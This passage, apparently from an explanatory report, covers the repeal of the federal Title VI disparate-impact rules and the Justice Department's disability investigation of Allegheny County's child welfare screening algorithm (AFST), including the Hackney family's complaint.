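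Families could not bring such a case themselves, however, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs could sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. That left federal departments to enforce the rules against unequal effects, and they seldom did. In the Federal Register, the Justice Department describes its enforcement since that ruling as "minimal and sporadic". The department had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of its own grant recipients in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and it does not track how many concerned only unequal effects.

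Even that limited protection has now gone:

- April 23, 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and ordered the repeal of the Title VI effects rules.
- December 10, 2025: The Justice Department's repeal took effect. It applies to organizations that the department funds.
- July 23, 2026: The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced its own repeal. This matters more for child welfare, because HHS is the sector's main federal funder.
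- September 2026: A federal judge permanently barred the Justice Department and the Environmental Protection Agency from enforcing certain Title VI effects requirements against Louisiana entities, as reported by Dickerson (2026), in *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*.

According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, HHS removed these provisions without inviting public comment, and the change took effect immediately. As of late 2026, a child welfare agency therefore does not violate Title VI merely because its model flags more Black families than white ones.

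Agencies can still measure those gaps. The Justice Department kept a regulation directing its grant recipients to have racial and ethnic data on the people they serve, and both departments say that statistical disparities can help prove intentional discrimination. In July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi advised recipients of federal money to check the racial impact of their neutral criteria. Months later, her department stopped holding them liable for that impact, a tension that Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out. An agency therefore takes much less legal risk by auditing its model by race than by using the results to set different cutoffs for Black and white families.

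### The Justice Department's disability investigation

The only federal civil rights investigation known to concern the AFST is about disability. WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) carries an Associated Press report that the investigation began with complaints several people filed about the tool in the fall of 2022. Two sources said that Justice Department lawyers had urged them to file. The tool had at times used diagnoses of mental and developmental disorders, and data on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with disabilities and low incomes.

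ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes the case of Andrew and Lauren Hackney, for whom Frank filed one of the complaints. In 2021, they took their seven-month-old daughter to a hospital because she was not eating enough, and the county took her into custody. Lauren Hackney has an attention disorder that can cause memory loss, and her husband has lasting damage from a stroke. Frank says a caseworker told them that "the machine" had labeled them high-risk. This account seems inconsistent with the county's policy that caseworkers do not see the scores, and it does not show that the score influenced the removal.

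Robyn Powell, a law professor who specializes in the rights of disabled parents, argues that the Americans with Disabilities Act bars public agencies from using screening criteria that single out disabled people. If she is right, the law restricts a model's inputs more directly than the rules on race do. Putnam-Hornstein responds that every child welfare risk assessment she knows of, including those that staff fill in by hand, considers parents' mental health and drug use. The county told the Associated Press that disability data helped predict removals, and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. Both sides could be partly right. A diagnosis can predict removal because a child is in danger or because officials assume that a disabled parent cannot cope.

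Officials do sometimes make that assumption. In December 2024, the Justice Department found that Arizona's child welfare agency had discriminated against parents with disabilities, in one case by relying on stereotypes rather than anything specific the mother had done. A model trained on decisions like that would learn to treat her diagnosis as a sign of danger.

Frank says the department formally opened its investigation of the AFST in February 2023. The department declined to comment, and a county spokesman told ABC 17 News that the county does not discuss legal matters. Neither has announced an outcome.
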